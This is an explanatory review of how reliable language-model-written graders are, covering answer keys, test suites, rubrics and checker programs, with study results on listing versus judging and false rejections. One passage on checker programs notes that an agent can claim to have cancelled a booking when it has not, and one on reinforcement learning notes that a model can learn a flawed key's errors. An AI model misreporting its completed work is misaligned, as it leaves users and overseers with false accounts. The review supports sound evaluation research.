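# Reliability of answer keys, tests and rubrics written by language models

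## What does it mean for a model to write the grader?

A grader is anything used to decide whether an output is correct, such as the answer key to an exam question, the tests a program has to pass, or the marking scheme for an essay. Researchers who work on large language models need graders to score outputs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and to tell good attempts from bad in several common training methods. People have written most graders by hand. That is slow and expensive, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out in *Veritas* (2026), and it does not keep up with tasks that arrive without a grader. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, gives the example of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Developers increasingly ask language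 models to write graders instead.

Solving a task requires only one valid solution, but a grader must accept every valid solution, including ones its writer would never have thought of, and still reject the invalid ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and adds that the grader's writer must therefore separate what the task requires from what it leaves open.

### Four kinds of grader

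The simplest kind of grader is an answer key, a stored list of the outputs that count as correct. A key with a single entry is usually called a reference answer. Suppose the task is to give one English word for something that serves as a model for making copies. WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by meaning, supplies a key with three entries: archetype, original and pilot. An answer is graded by checking whether the submitted word is in the list.

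A test suite grades a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected outputs. For a function that splits a string of brackets into balanced groups, one test might supply "() (())" and expect "()" and "(())". A program normally has to pass every test to be graded correct.

Open-ended writing has no expected output to compare with, so developers grade it with rubrics. A rubric is a set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check separately. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. For example, a rubric for summaries of a court ruling could include the questions "Does the summary state which party won?" and "Does it give the court's reason?" Another language model now usually answers these questions for each summary.

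The last kind is the checker program, which inspects the result of a task by running code. When its output is a number used in training, it is a reward function. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, has to cancel a flight booking. The checker can compare the airline's database before and after, and return 1 if the booking is gone and the other records are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the database priority over the agent's messages, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

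Models now write answer keys, tests and rubrics, and developers use the resulting verdicts as benchmark labels, as filters for training data, or directly as rewards. To filter training data, they collect many attempts at a task and train on the ones that pass. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model invents tasks on imitation websites and writes a validation program for each one. The program examines the state of the site at the end of an attempt and returns a pass-or-fail reward. *RLAR* (2026) describes an agent that writes Python scripts for the same purpose, such as one that extracts the final answer from a mathematical solution or one that runs generated code against test cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the older arrangement was one fixed checker for a whole dataset. When each task has its own grader, every additional task adds another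 chance that a grader is wrong.

### The acceptable set and the accepted set

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to describe the quality of a grader. V is the set of all candidate outputs. The acceptable set, S*, contains every output in V that satisfies the task. The accepted set, Ŝ (pronounced "S-hat"), contains every output in V that the grader accepts. For a perfect grader, the two sets are identical. A correct output that the grader marks wrong is a false rejection, which many papers call a false negative. A wrong output that the grader marks correct is a false acceptance, or false positive.

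Recall is the share of the acceptable set that the grader accepts. Precision is the share of the accepted set that is truly correct. If |A| stands for the number of members of a set A, and ∩ for the members that two sets have in common, then

recall = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |S*|

precision = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ|

F1 = 2 |Ŝ ∩ S*| / (|Ŝ| + |S*|)

F1 combines recall and precision into one number. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two.

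One arithmetic task from Chen and colleagues illustrates the formulas: give a whole number from 20 to 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. Twenty numbers in that range are divisible by 3 and thirteen by 5. Four (30, 45, 60 and 75) are divisible by both, so the acceptable set has 20 + 13 − 4 = 29 members. Suppose a model writes a key that omits 35, 51 and 70 and wrongly includes 52. The key has 27 entries, 26 of them right. Its recall is 26/29, or 0.897, its precision is 26/27, or 0.963, and its F1 is 52/56, or 0.929.

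The harmonic mean matters when a key's precision and recall are far apart. A key whose only entry is 30 has perfect precision but a recall of 1/29. The ordinary average of the two is 0.52, which makes the key look mediocre, but its F1 is 0.07. A key that lists every whole number from 1 to 100 has perfect recall, a precision of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.45.

This literature often uses two other rates. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, which is 3 out of 29 in the example. Over the whole acceptable set, it always equals 1 minus the recall. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. It has no fixed relation to precision, because it depends on how many wrong outputs there are. If V consists of the numbers from 1 to 100, 71 of them are wrong and the key accepts one of those, so the rate is 1.4%. If V runs to 1,000,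 the rate falls to 0.1%, even though the key is the same and its precision is still 0.963.

Nobody can count all the programs or essays that would satisfy a task, so researchers collect a pool of outputs whose correctness they have established in some other way, run the grader on the pool, and report the same measures. The results depend partly on the pool. A grader that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 0.9 on a pool in which half the outputs are correct. On a pool in which one output in ten is correct, its precision is 0.5, because it accepts as many wrong outputs as correct ones. The results also depend on how often each answer occurs. If nearly everybody answers the number task with 30 or 60, a key without 51 will seldom reject anyone, even though its recall over the full set is unchanged.

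### Too strict and too lenient

A grader can be "incomplete" in two ways that have opposite effects. An answer key accepts any output that matches at least one of its entries, so removing an entry shrinks the set of accepted outputs. With a test suite, a program must pass every test, so removing one leaves the set of accepted programs the same or makes it larger.

A key that omits a correct answer is too strict. When Chen and colleagues had a model write the key for the word task, it listed "archetype" and "original" but left out "pilot", so a respondent who gives "pilot" gets no credit. The key was also too lenient by WordNet's standard, because it included several words that WordNet does not list under this meaning, among them "copy", "specimen" and "prototype". But many English speakers would defend "prototype", and the researchers acknowledge that WordNet omits some genuine synonyms,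 so comparing a key with WordNet can count correct answers as errors. The number task avoids this problem because arithmetic determines which answers are acceptable.

A missing requirement makes a rubric or a test suite too lenient. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) starts from the fact that a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. If no test for a sorting function supplies an empty list, the suite accepts a function that crashes on empty lists. Some requirements are easy to miss because they are not in the task description. Zhang and colleagues mention a customer-service agent asked to issue a refund. Company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation first and to report to the customer afterwards. A program that checks only for the refund will pass an agent that did neither.

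Rubrics often award points instead of requiring an output to meet every criterion. A missing criterion has much the same effect in these rubrics. An output that violates it loses no points, so it can pass when it should have failed.

The opposite fault is an invented requirement, a condition the task never stated, which makes a rubric or test suite too strict. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a model wrote a test suite for the bracket-splitting function above that required the function to raise a ValueError, Python's standard error for an unsuitable value, on malformed strings. The task description contains nothing about malformed strings. The benchmark's reference implementation, a program known to be correct, raises no such error, so it failed the suite. Correct programs also fail a test whose expected output was miscalculated, because they return the right value.

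Yin and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a checker for a bank's customer-service agent. The model that wrote the checker included a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless, read-only query that looks up a customer's past disputes. The checker therefore failed agents that had done the job properly but had run that query along the way. The list is in effect a small answer key inside a program, and leaving out the query added a ban that was not in the task.

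One grader can have both faults. A suite might require the ValueError and never test nested brackets, so it would reject good programs and accept some bad ones. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different programs.

### Listing the members or stating a rule

A grader can specify its accepted set in two ways. It can list the members, as an answer key does, or state a rule that an output must satisfy. Chen and colleagues use the logicians' terms, extensional for the list and intensional for the rule. The number task allows both. The extensional grader is a list of 29 numbers, and the intensional grader is one line of code that accepts n if it lies between 20 and 80 and is divisible by 3 or 5. The code can't accidentally omit 51, as a list can, because it doesn't list individual numbers. It can be wrong in other ways. For example, if its author writes "and" where the task has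 "or", it accepts only four numbers.

Rules have an advantage over stored answers when a task has many solutions and each is easy to check. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training tasks, a Sudoku puzzle may have several solutions, so the checker tests whether the submitted grid obeys the puzzle's constraints instead of comparing it with a stored solution.

A grader for programs or essays has to use a rule, which states conditions in the form of tests or criteria, because no list could hold every good answer. One correct program can be turned into another endlessly by renaming a variable, reordering two independent steps or choosing a different algorithm. Changing a sentence in an essay likewise gives a new essay that may be just as good.

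A test suite, however, is a limited kind of rule. The one-line rule for the number task merely restates the task, but whoever writes a test suite starts from a prose description, perhaps with a few examples, and must choose inputs and work out what a correct program returns for each. Poorly chosen inputs leave requirements unchecked, and mistakes in the expected outputs cause the suite to reject correct programs. Even a suite with neither defect covers only the chosen inputs. The alternative is a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, together with software that tries to prove that a program meets it for all inputs. This removes the dependence on chosen inputs, but somebody still has to write a specification that correctly expresses the task.

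### One-shot writing, reasoning and model judges

In one-shot writing, the model produces the grader in a single pass. A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. To write the key for the number task this way, the model must choose each entry and decide when to stop without first testing the numbers it has not written down.

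With reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can test 20, 21, 22 and so on, then copy the numbers that pass into the key. For a test suite, it can work through what the function should return for each input. The extra text takes time and computation, and whether it helps depends on whether there is a procedure to carry out.

A developer can also do without a written grader and use a model judge, which is a language model that reads one output and decides whether it is correct. In the conventional set-up, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) formalises, the judge receives the task and an attempt at it and generates a score on a fixed scale. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Agent World Model* (2026) considers a judge that reads the record of an agent's actions, a program that inspects changes in a database, and a judge that receives the program's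 findings. A rubric also normally needs a model judge to apply its criteria.

Models tend to be better at judging a single candidate answer than at listing all the correct ones, which is an advantage of using a model as the judge. However, the verdict inherits the judging model's biases, and the judge has to run again for every output. A key or checker program takes little compute to run, and any mistake in it is systematic, so a key that wrongly omits 51 rejects that answer every time.

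Systematic mistakes matter most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of each output supplies the reward. The model makes many attempts at each task, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. *TritonRL* (2025) explains that developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming because answers and unit tests make automatic checks feasible there. Under the faulty key for the number task, a model earns 0 for answering either 51 or 22, and 1 for answering 52. The training algorithm has no other information about which answers are correct, so the model can learn the key's errors.

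## Can a model list every acceptable answer?

To write an answer key, a model has to list every answer that deserves credit. Chen and colleagues tested how well models do this on tasks simple enough for a computer to work out every acceptable answer, so any answer missing from a model's list is the model's mistake.

### Listing words and judging them

The main experiment uses 240 lists of 15 English words. Each list comes with one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". In the listing condition, the model sees the whole list and must name every word that satisfies the rule. In the judging condition, the same model sees one word at a time and answers yes or no. The researchers scored both conditions with F1. The models had to reply immediately, without reasoning, and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable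 next token.

Neither condition tests memory. All 15 words are in the prompt, and a model needs no knowledge beyond spelling to apply the rules.

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. The smallest has 3 billion parameters (3B) and the largest 72 billion. They then repeated it with lists of whole numbers and the rules "is even", "is divisible by 3", "is greater than 50" and "is prime". The F1 scores were:

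| Qwen2.5 model | Words, listing | Words, judging | Numbers, listing | Numbers, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.660 | 0.936 |
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 1.000 |

Larger models write better lists, but every model is better at judging answers than at listing them. On words, the gap is 0.34 for the 3B model, 0.25 for the 7B model and 0.29 for the two largest. On numbers, it is 0.21 for the largest model.

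The judging scores for words are not especially good. The 72B model judges 88% of words correctly, but only about five words in each list satisfy the rule, so a model that always answered no would be right two-thirds of the time. Spelling is probably part of the problem, since language models process tokens rather than individual letters, so the number lists are a cleaner test. The 7B and 72B models could tell almost without error which numbers belonged, but the lists they wrote still scored only 0.699 and 0.787.

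F1 also varies a good deal with the rule. The 72B model scores 0.730 when it lists words of eight letters or more and 0.316 when it lists words ending in "s".

Models from other developers also score higher at judging words than at listing them, but the size of the gap varies widely. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.439 when listing words and 0.567 when judging them, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.485 and 0.676. The gap is 0.339 for Microsoft's Phi-4 but only 0.044 for Mistral-7B. These figures are also sensitive to technical details. Chen and colleagues re-ran the Llama and Mistral models after finding that their scripts had put a duplicate start-of-text marker in the prompts. The correction widened both Llama gaps and shrank Mistral's from 0.079 to 0.044.

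For a training experiment, the 14B model also wrote one-shot keys for number tasks like the "divisible by 3 or 5" example in the previous section. On 60 of these tasks, its keys had a recall of 0.926 and a precision of 0.987. They were far better than the same model's lists of matching numbers from a given set, even though the rules are more complicated than "is even". This may be because the model has met sequences such as the primes or the multiples of 4 in ascending order many times in training, while the matching members of an arbitrary list are new text. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result shows that even an older model working in one pass can list the answers to some tasks well.

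### Format, wording and training

To write a free-form list, a model has to choose the right words, copy them accurately, avoid repeating them, and decide when to stop. To measure how much the last three demands hurt performance, Chen and colleagues had the three smaller Qwen models fill in a form instead. Each model had to return every word in the list with "true" or "false" beside it, in JSON, a standard data format. This fixes the length of the reply in advance, so the model doesn't have to decide when to stop.

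F1 rose from 0.207 to 0.300 for the 3B model, from 0.343 to 0.364 for the 7B model and from 0.396 to 0.528 for the 14B model. The starting values are lower than in the table because this run used a different prompt format and reply length limit. The 7B model's small gain is hard to interpret because 12% of its replies did not follow the required format. All three models still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than when they judged word by word.

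The 3B model often failed at the more basic task of copying words from the prompt. In its free-form lists, 42% of the words did not appear in the prompt, compared with 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model. Copying errors therefore explain much of the 3B model's failure but almost none of the 14B model's.

In a related experiment that included the 72B model, models had to answer yes or no for each of the 15 words in a single reply. The 14B model reached an F1 of 0.590, compared with 0.734 when it judged the words in separate calls and the researchers scored its verdicts as a list. For the 72B model the two figures were almost the same, 0.714 and 0.718, while its free-form lists scored 0.483. The largest model can evidently apply a rule to 15 words in one pass, but it does much worse when it has to write down only the words that match.

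This narrows the finding for large models. A developer who already has a complete set of candidates can ask the model to judge each one separately and get a key about as good as those judgments. But many keys have no such set to start from. For example, nobody can give the model a short list of every word that might be a synonym, or every name that might answer a history question.

Smaller changes to the prompt made less difference. Shuffling the order of the words changed F1 by about 0.02 on average. Across four wordings of the request, the 14B model's F1 ranged from 0.460 to 0.572, still well below its judging score of 0.761.

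Another possible cause is instruction tuning, which trains a text-predicting base model to follow instructions and could also teach it to give short answers. Chen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7B model, using the same prompt with three worked examples. The two versions had nearly identical F1 scores, 0.384 and 0.382. The base model listed 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, so it was hardly stopping too soon. The tuned model listed 6.8 words, or 5.5 when the researchers used its normal chat format, which also raised its F1 to 0.417. This comparison covers only one model size.

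These list lengths suggest that the keys include many wrong words as well as omitting acceptable ones, although the study's subtitle, *Silent Omissions in LLM-Authored Acceptable Sets*, emphasizes the omissions. An F1 of 0.417 on lists of about five and a half words corresponds to roughly two correct words and three wrong ones. Such a key also leaves out more than half the acceptable set.

### Listing synonyms

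Word lists with mechanical rules are very different from the questions people write keys for, so Chen and colleagues also used WordNet, the source of the "archetype, original, pilot" example. They took 240 meanings, each with three to eight single-word entries. For each meaning, they gave the model a definition and an example sentence and asked it to list every English word with that meaning. In the judging condition, the model saw one candidate at a time. The wrong candidates were closely related words, such as opposites, broader terms and names of neighbouring concepts.

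The listing scores show recall rising with model size while precision falls after the 7B model:

| Qwen2.5 model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 7B | 0.364 | 0.223 | 0.248 |
| 14B | 0.448 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
| 72B | 0.581 | 0.129 | 0.191 |

The measured precision is a lower bound, because the scoring counts synonyms missing from WordNet as errors. A model with a larger vocabulary will probably list more of these words, so its measured precision can fall even if its real precision stays the same or rises. This also distorts the F1 scores, which is why they appear to show that the 72B model writes worse keys than the 7B model.

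Recall is more informative because it is measured only against words that WordNet lists. If those entries are sound, each one the model leaves out is a real omission. The 72B model missed 42% of the listed words. Its recall over all English synonyms could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the synonyms missing from WordNet it finds.

A larger sample gave similar results. When the 14B model wrote keys for 2,400 WordNet meanings, their recall was 0.507, and 2,157 of the keys omitted at least one of WordNet's words for the meaning. On about nine questions in ten, a respondent could therefore lose credit for giving a synonym that WordNet lists.

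In the judging condition, F1 rises from 0.331 for the 3B model to 0.786 for the 72B model, far above the listing scores. Chen and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value. A genuine synonym missing from WordNet counts against the model when it writes a list, but hardly ever comes up when it judges candidates. The judging test also uses a small, balanced set of words, whereas listing requires searching an entire vocabulary. The comparison between listing and judging therefore relies on the word and number lists, and the synonym test mainly shows how much a key can omit when the model must recall the answers from memory.

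### Asking for a rule instead of a list

In one control, Chen and colleagues reused the original word lists and asked the models to write a short Python function that returns True for a word that satisfies the rule and False for any other. They ran the function on all 15 words and treated the accepted words as the model's list.

Every function ran, and the resulting F1 was 0.999 for the 3B model, 0.978 for the 7B model and 0.999 for the 14B model. The 3B model had scored 0.259 when it listed the same set of words itself instead of specifying it in code.

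The models therefore had the rules right but made mistakes when checking the 15 words and writing down the matches. With the function, Python does both. It checks spelling without error, so the functions also beat the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. The 14B model scored 0.475 when it listed the matches, 0.734 when its separate verdicts were scored as a list, and 0.999 with the function. About half of the total improvement comes from avoiding listing errors, and the other half from avoiding misjudgments of individual words.

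For a developer, this is a reason to put the rule in the grader whenever there is one.

The method depends on having the rule, though, and in this experiment the prompt supplied it. The model only had to translate "contains a double letter" into a line of code. No similar line of code can pick out synonyms of "pilot". Test suites fall in between, because their requirements are stated only in prose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models can infer a rule from examples. Such a test would help show where the advantage of writing rules ends.

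### Stronger models

Qwen2.5 was already an old family when the study was published in August 2026, so Chen and colleagues also tested newer ones. Qwen3, Alibaba's next generation, did slightly better at both listing and judging, but the gap between the two was no smaller. On the word lists, the 14B model scored 0.497 at listing and 0.795 at judging.

The researchers then ran two stronger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off. On the word lists, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 for listing and 0.932 for judging, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.881 and 0.961. On the number lists, the gap between the two scores was smaller for GPT-5.1 (0.041) than for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.140). Each model therefore still had a clear gap on one kind of list. When they could reason first, both models wrote nearly perfect word lists.

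These scores cast doubt on whether the large gap in the Qwen2.5 table describes current models. The gap runs in the same direction for every model that Chen and colleagues tested, but its size ranges from 0.04 to 0.34 on the same word lists. The rules are also very simple. More complicated rules would presumably make both listing and judging harder, but the study does not show which would suffer more. The study is a preprint, and one team designed all the tasks, so other researchers' results are especially important.

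### Lists from memory

Several benchmarks ask models to name every member of a set without showing them any candidates. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws on authoritative sources for sets with definite limits, such as the 88 constellations that astronomers officially recognise. Its 1,183 questions have an average of 18 correct answers each. Eleven open models answered in one pass, with F1 scores from 0.053 to 0.369. Larger or newer models did not always score well. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 0.122, below the much smaller Gemma-3-4B at 0.165.

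In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) obtained similar scores from stronger models. People wrote the benchmark's 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, and each has three to ten correct answers. Some questions ask only for a list, such as the songs by one performer that received a certain nomination, while others also ask for details about each item. GPT-5.4, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, had an F1 of 0.365 overall and 0.445 on the plain lists. The scoring shares a weakness with the WordNet test, because the researchers checked the completeness of each reference list against a single Wikipedia table. However, an audit of 481 questions found errors in only 1.7% of them.

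Low scores on such questions could mean that models have not learned the answers, or that they have learned them but fail to list them. To separate the two, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.346 to 0.847, and that of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rose from 0.160 to 0.805. The models still had to find the rows that met the conditions and write them out, so strong models can evidently produce fairly complete lists in one pass when the prompt contains the facts.

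Missing knowledge is therefore the main obstacle on *ListQA*, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their word lists so that knowledge could not matter. The two results are compatible, because Claude Opus 4.6 with the page supplied performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 does on the word lists, and weak models struggle in both studies. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model from the French company Mistral, reached only 0.376 even with the page. Listing itself seems to be a serious limitation for small models and a modest one for the strongest, whose scores fall far more because of missing knowledge. However, *ListQA* has no judging condition, so it cannot show whether a model would have recognised the answers it left out.

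The remaining errors may occur because the model can't tell when a list is finished. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model which lists items from a document in one pass has no principled way to tell that it has found them all. If so, unlimited space for the reply would not prevent omissions. The paper proposes an outer program that sets the structure of the search and calls the model repeatedly to fill in each part.

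*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) offers a closer parallel to the contrast between judging and listing, using logic programs whose solutions are sets of facts. Models judged whether a proposed set was a solution with 61% to 66% accuracy, depending on how many solutions the program had. When they had to produce solutions themselves, their answers matched exactly in 26% of cases for programs with two solutions and 21% for programs with three. Chen and colleagues found a contrast in the same direction, but the figures here exaggerate it, because guessing can do quite well on yes-or-no questions, while a single wrong fact rules out an exact match.

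### Which answers go missing

Evidence that models leave out correct answers more often than they add wrong ones dates back to at least 2023. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested models on sequences with more than one valid continuation, such as 1, 2, 4, which can continue with 7 or 8. When models were asked for every possible answer, precision was high, but recall never exceeded 0.41 for continuations and 0.49 for explanations of the sequence. Recall rose quickly when the prompt contained more worked examples, which suggests that the models could already produce more of the answers, but that prompts with fewer examples had not made clear how complete the answer should be.

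*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) reports the same imbalance in questions about genes, such as which proteins are related to a gene or what other names it has. Precision was almost always higher than recall across the models tested, even though the questions were multiple choice and the correct answers were among the options.

Results on another set of exam questions are more mixed. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine, includes 2,386 questions with several correct options, 3.5 on average. Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.475 on the word lists of Chen and colleagues, selected 3.4 options per question, with precision and recall both above 0.90. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, selected only 1.84 and had a recall of 0.422, while Gemma-3-12B tended to select too many.

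A model can score well on these questions by selecting many options, so the Qwen2.5-14B result contradicts the word-list experiment less than it first appears to. If each question has five options, as is common in such exams, choosing all five would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.70. Selecting exactly the right set is much harder. The best model on *TCMQA* did so for 55% of the questions with several answers, compared with 80% of those with one. An answer key with one missing entry is still faulty, so the share of exactly correct sets is the better guide to how often a key would be complete.

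These studies give little information about which answers a model is likely to omit. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, investigated this with 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A response counted as complete if it included all the documented answers and nothing incorrect. Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave complete responses to 52.4% of the questions. It gave some but not all of the documented answers on another 45.3%, and failed outright on 2.4%.

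Some of these omissions may come from the wording of the questions. The question about Mother Teresa asks what birth date "was reported", in the singular, which implies a single answer. Pan and colleagues also found that models gave complete responses more often when more documents in a collection of web text supported the less common answer. They used the collection as a rough substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common answer went with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete responses.

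If model-written keys follow this pattern, they will tend to omit the correct answers that the fewest sources mention. These omissions would affect few respondents, but those respondents would lose credit for correct answers. Using several models might not solve the problem. When Pan and colleagues took the best response to each question from all 32 models, 206 questions still had no complete answer.

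## Do model-written tests accept correct programs?

A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. A wrong expected output makes the test reject correct programs, while poorly chosen inputs let faulty programs pass.

Suppose a function has to count the words in a string of letters and spaces, and one or more spaces can separate two words. In Python, `len(text.split())` does this correctly. A common mistake is to write `len(text.split(" "))`, which cuts the string at every space and counts the empty piece between two adjacent spaces as a word. If "red" and "blue" have two spaces between them, this version returns 3 instead of 2.

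Suppose a model writes two tests for the function. One supplies "one two three" and expects 3. The other supplies "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and expects 8, because the model has miscounted the nine words. Both programs return 9, so both fail. The suite rejects the faulty program only by accident, since neither input contains adjacent spaces. With the 8 corrected to 9, the suite accepts both programs. It needs a third test, with two spaces between "red" and "blue" and an expected output of 2, to tell them apart.

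A single wrong expected output can make a test suite reject correct programs, and longer suites are more likely to contain one. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being right, a suite of ten tests is free of errors only 35% of the time.

### Suites written from a description

Chen and colleagues measured how many correct programs model-written test suites accept. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to older benchmarks of short Python functions. They collected solutions to the 164 HumanEval+ problems from two Qwen2.5 models and used the benchmark's own tests to sort them into 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones. They built a similar pool for the 378 MBPP+ problems.

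Each model then read the description of a function, without any code that solves it, and wrote a test suite in one pass. The researchers ran the programs from the pool through these suites, counting a crash or a timeout as a rejection. The results for Qwen2.5 were:

| Qwen2.5 model | HumanEval+, correct programs accepted | HumanEval+, wrong programs caught | MBPP+, correct programs accepted | MBPP+, wrong programs caught |
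|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 33.1% | 93.7% | 35.7% | 94.0% |
| 7B | 18.6% | 98.0% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| 14B | 28.9% | 97.1% | 27.0% | 97.2% |
| 72B | 42.2% | 96.6% | 44.1% | 96.6% |

Every model's test suites rejected more than half of the correct programs. Larger models' suites accepted more correct programs only at the top of the size range, and the 3B model's suites accepted more than those of the 7B and 14B models.

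The other open models did no better. On HumanEval+, suites by Llama-3.2-3B accepted 20.9% of the correct programs, those by Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10.1%, and those by Mistral-7B only 5.4%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 reached 36.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 44.1%, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B, which is a much weaker model. (Reasoning improved the suites of Claude Opus 4.8 but not those of GPT-5.1.)

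Prompt wording matters more here than it did for word lists. Three alternative prompts raised the 14B model's figure from 28.9% to between 37.6% and 50.5%, and the best of them put it above the 72B model's result with the default prompt. The default prompt asked for a "thorough" suite, which may have led the models to add doubtful edge cases, although the study did not isolate the effect of that word. Chen and colleagues tried the alternatives only on the 14B model, but a better prompt might also raise the figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8.

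"Correct" here means only that a program passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the 1,560 programs could contain bugs that those tests miss, and a suite would be right to reject them. Such bugs can't explain much of the result, because the suites also rejected the benchmarks' reference implementations. The 72B model's suites accepted the reference for 39% of HumanEval+ problems and 34% of MBPP+ problems.

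The figures are also less precise than they would be with 1,560 independent programs, because a wrong expected value usually rejects every correct solution to a problem at once. The sample is effectively 164 test suites, and the 95% confidence interval around the 72B model's 39% runs from 32% to 46%.

### What a high catch rate means

The catch rates of 94–98% don't show that the suites accept correct programs, because a suite that rejected every program would catch all the wrong ones. The Mistral-7B suites rejected nearly every program. According to the precision and recall that Chen and colleagues report, these suites accepted about 84 of the 1,560 correct programs and 24 of the 904 wrong ones, which is a catch rate of 97%. Passing was only weak evidence that a program was correct, since about 78% of the programs that passed were correct, compared with 63% of the whole pool.

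The 72B model's suites are more informative, at least when they accept a program. They accepted about 658 correct programs and 31 wrong ones, so 96% of the programs that passed were correct. But they rejected about 902 correct programs and 873 wrong ones, so a program in this pool that failed was slightly more likely to be correct than wrong.

A developer who has plenty of attempts and trains only on those that pass may be able to tolerate these rejections of correct programs. The losses will be uneven across problems, because a suite with a wrong expected value rejects every correct attempt at its problem. But a developer who treats each failure as evidence of a bug will be wrong about half the time.

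Chen and colleagues also compared the suites with the same models' direct yes-or-no verdicts on the programs. The 72B model had an F1 of 0.895 as a judge and 0.586 with its suites, and the 14B model had 0.742 as a judge and 0.442 with its suites. Because 63% of the programs are correct, a judge that accepted all of them would score 0.775. The 72B model's verdicts clearly beat that baseline, but the 14B model's fall short of it, so their advantage over its suites is less impressive than it looks.

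### Why the suites reject correct programs

To find out what was wrong with the suites, Chen and colleagues had the 14B model write 164 more with a stricter prompt and ran each one on the reference implementation. The reference passed only 34 of them. Another 15 crashed, and the remaining 115 (70%) ran properly but failed the reference on an assertion, a line that checks for the expected behavior.

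Most of the faulty suites were therefore working code that tested for the wrong behaviour. Some contained a miscalculated value, like the 8 in the word-counting example. Others contained a made-up requirement, like the ValueError for malformed brackets in the first section. Chen and colleagues describe all 115 as over-specified, but their attempt to repair the suites suggests that wrong return values caused more of the failures than made-up requirements to raise an error.

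The suites also tended to be either sound or badly broken. Among the Qwen suites that accepted the reference, the false rejection rate on the other correct programs was about 5% or less. The rate was low partly because Qwen models had written both the suites and the programs. With correct programs from three other model families, the rate for the 14B model's suites rose from 1.0% to 6.4%, so some tests evidently check incidental features of one style of solution.

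*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) examined individual tests instead of whole suites. Three models wrote tests from problem descriptions, and a test counted as valid if the reference implementation passed it. The problems came from two harder Python benchmarks: BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks require functions from many software libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 problems that people wrote to avoid overlap with older benchmarks.

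When the models wrote the input and expected output in a single step, the share of valid tests was:

| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 70% |
| Gemma 12B | 35% | 38% |

These figures are consistent with the low acceptance rates for whole suites. Even if 70% of tests were valid, three independent tests would all be correct only 34% of the time. Errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a function is likely to get several of its tests wrong. Real suites should therefore be entirely correct somewhat more often than this calculation suggests.

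Validity improved by 4 to 10 percentage points when the models wrote the test and its input first, then filled in the expected output in a separate step. This is some evidence that working out the output is a separate difficulty from writing the rest of the test, although the two-step method also gave the models more opportunity to work through the problem.

Two graduate students classified a random sample of 100 invalid tests by cause. They agreed on 79%, and a third student settled the rest. The largest group, 28%, required behaviour that the description had not specified, such as sorting a list in place when the function only had to return a sorted list. Another 27% came from misunderstandings of the function's logic or edge cases, and 19% called a library function wrongly. A further 14% broke a stated limit on the inputs or required the wrong output format.

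The other 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. In those cases, a test may follow a reasonable reading of the description that differs from the reference implementation. An invalid test is therefore not always the model's mistake, but it will still reject programs that follow the reference.

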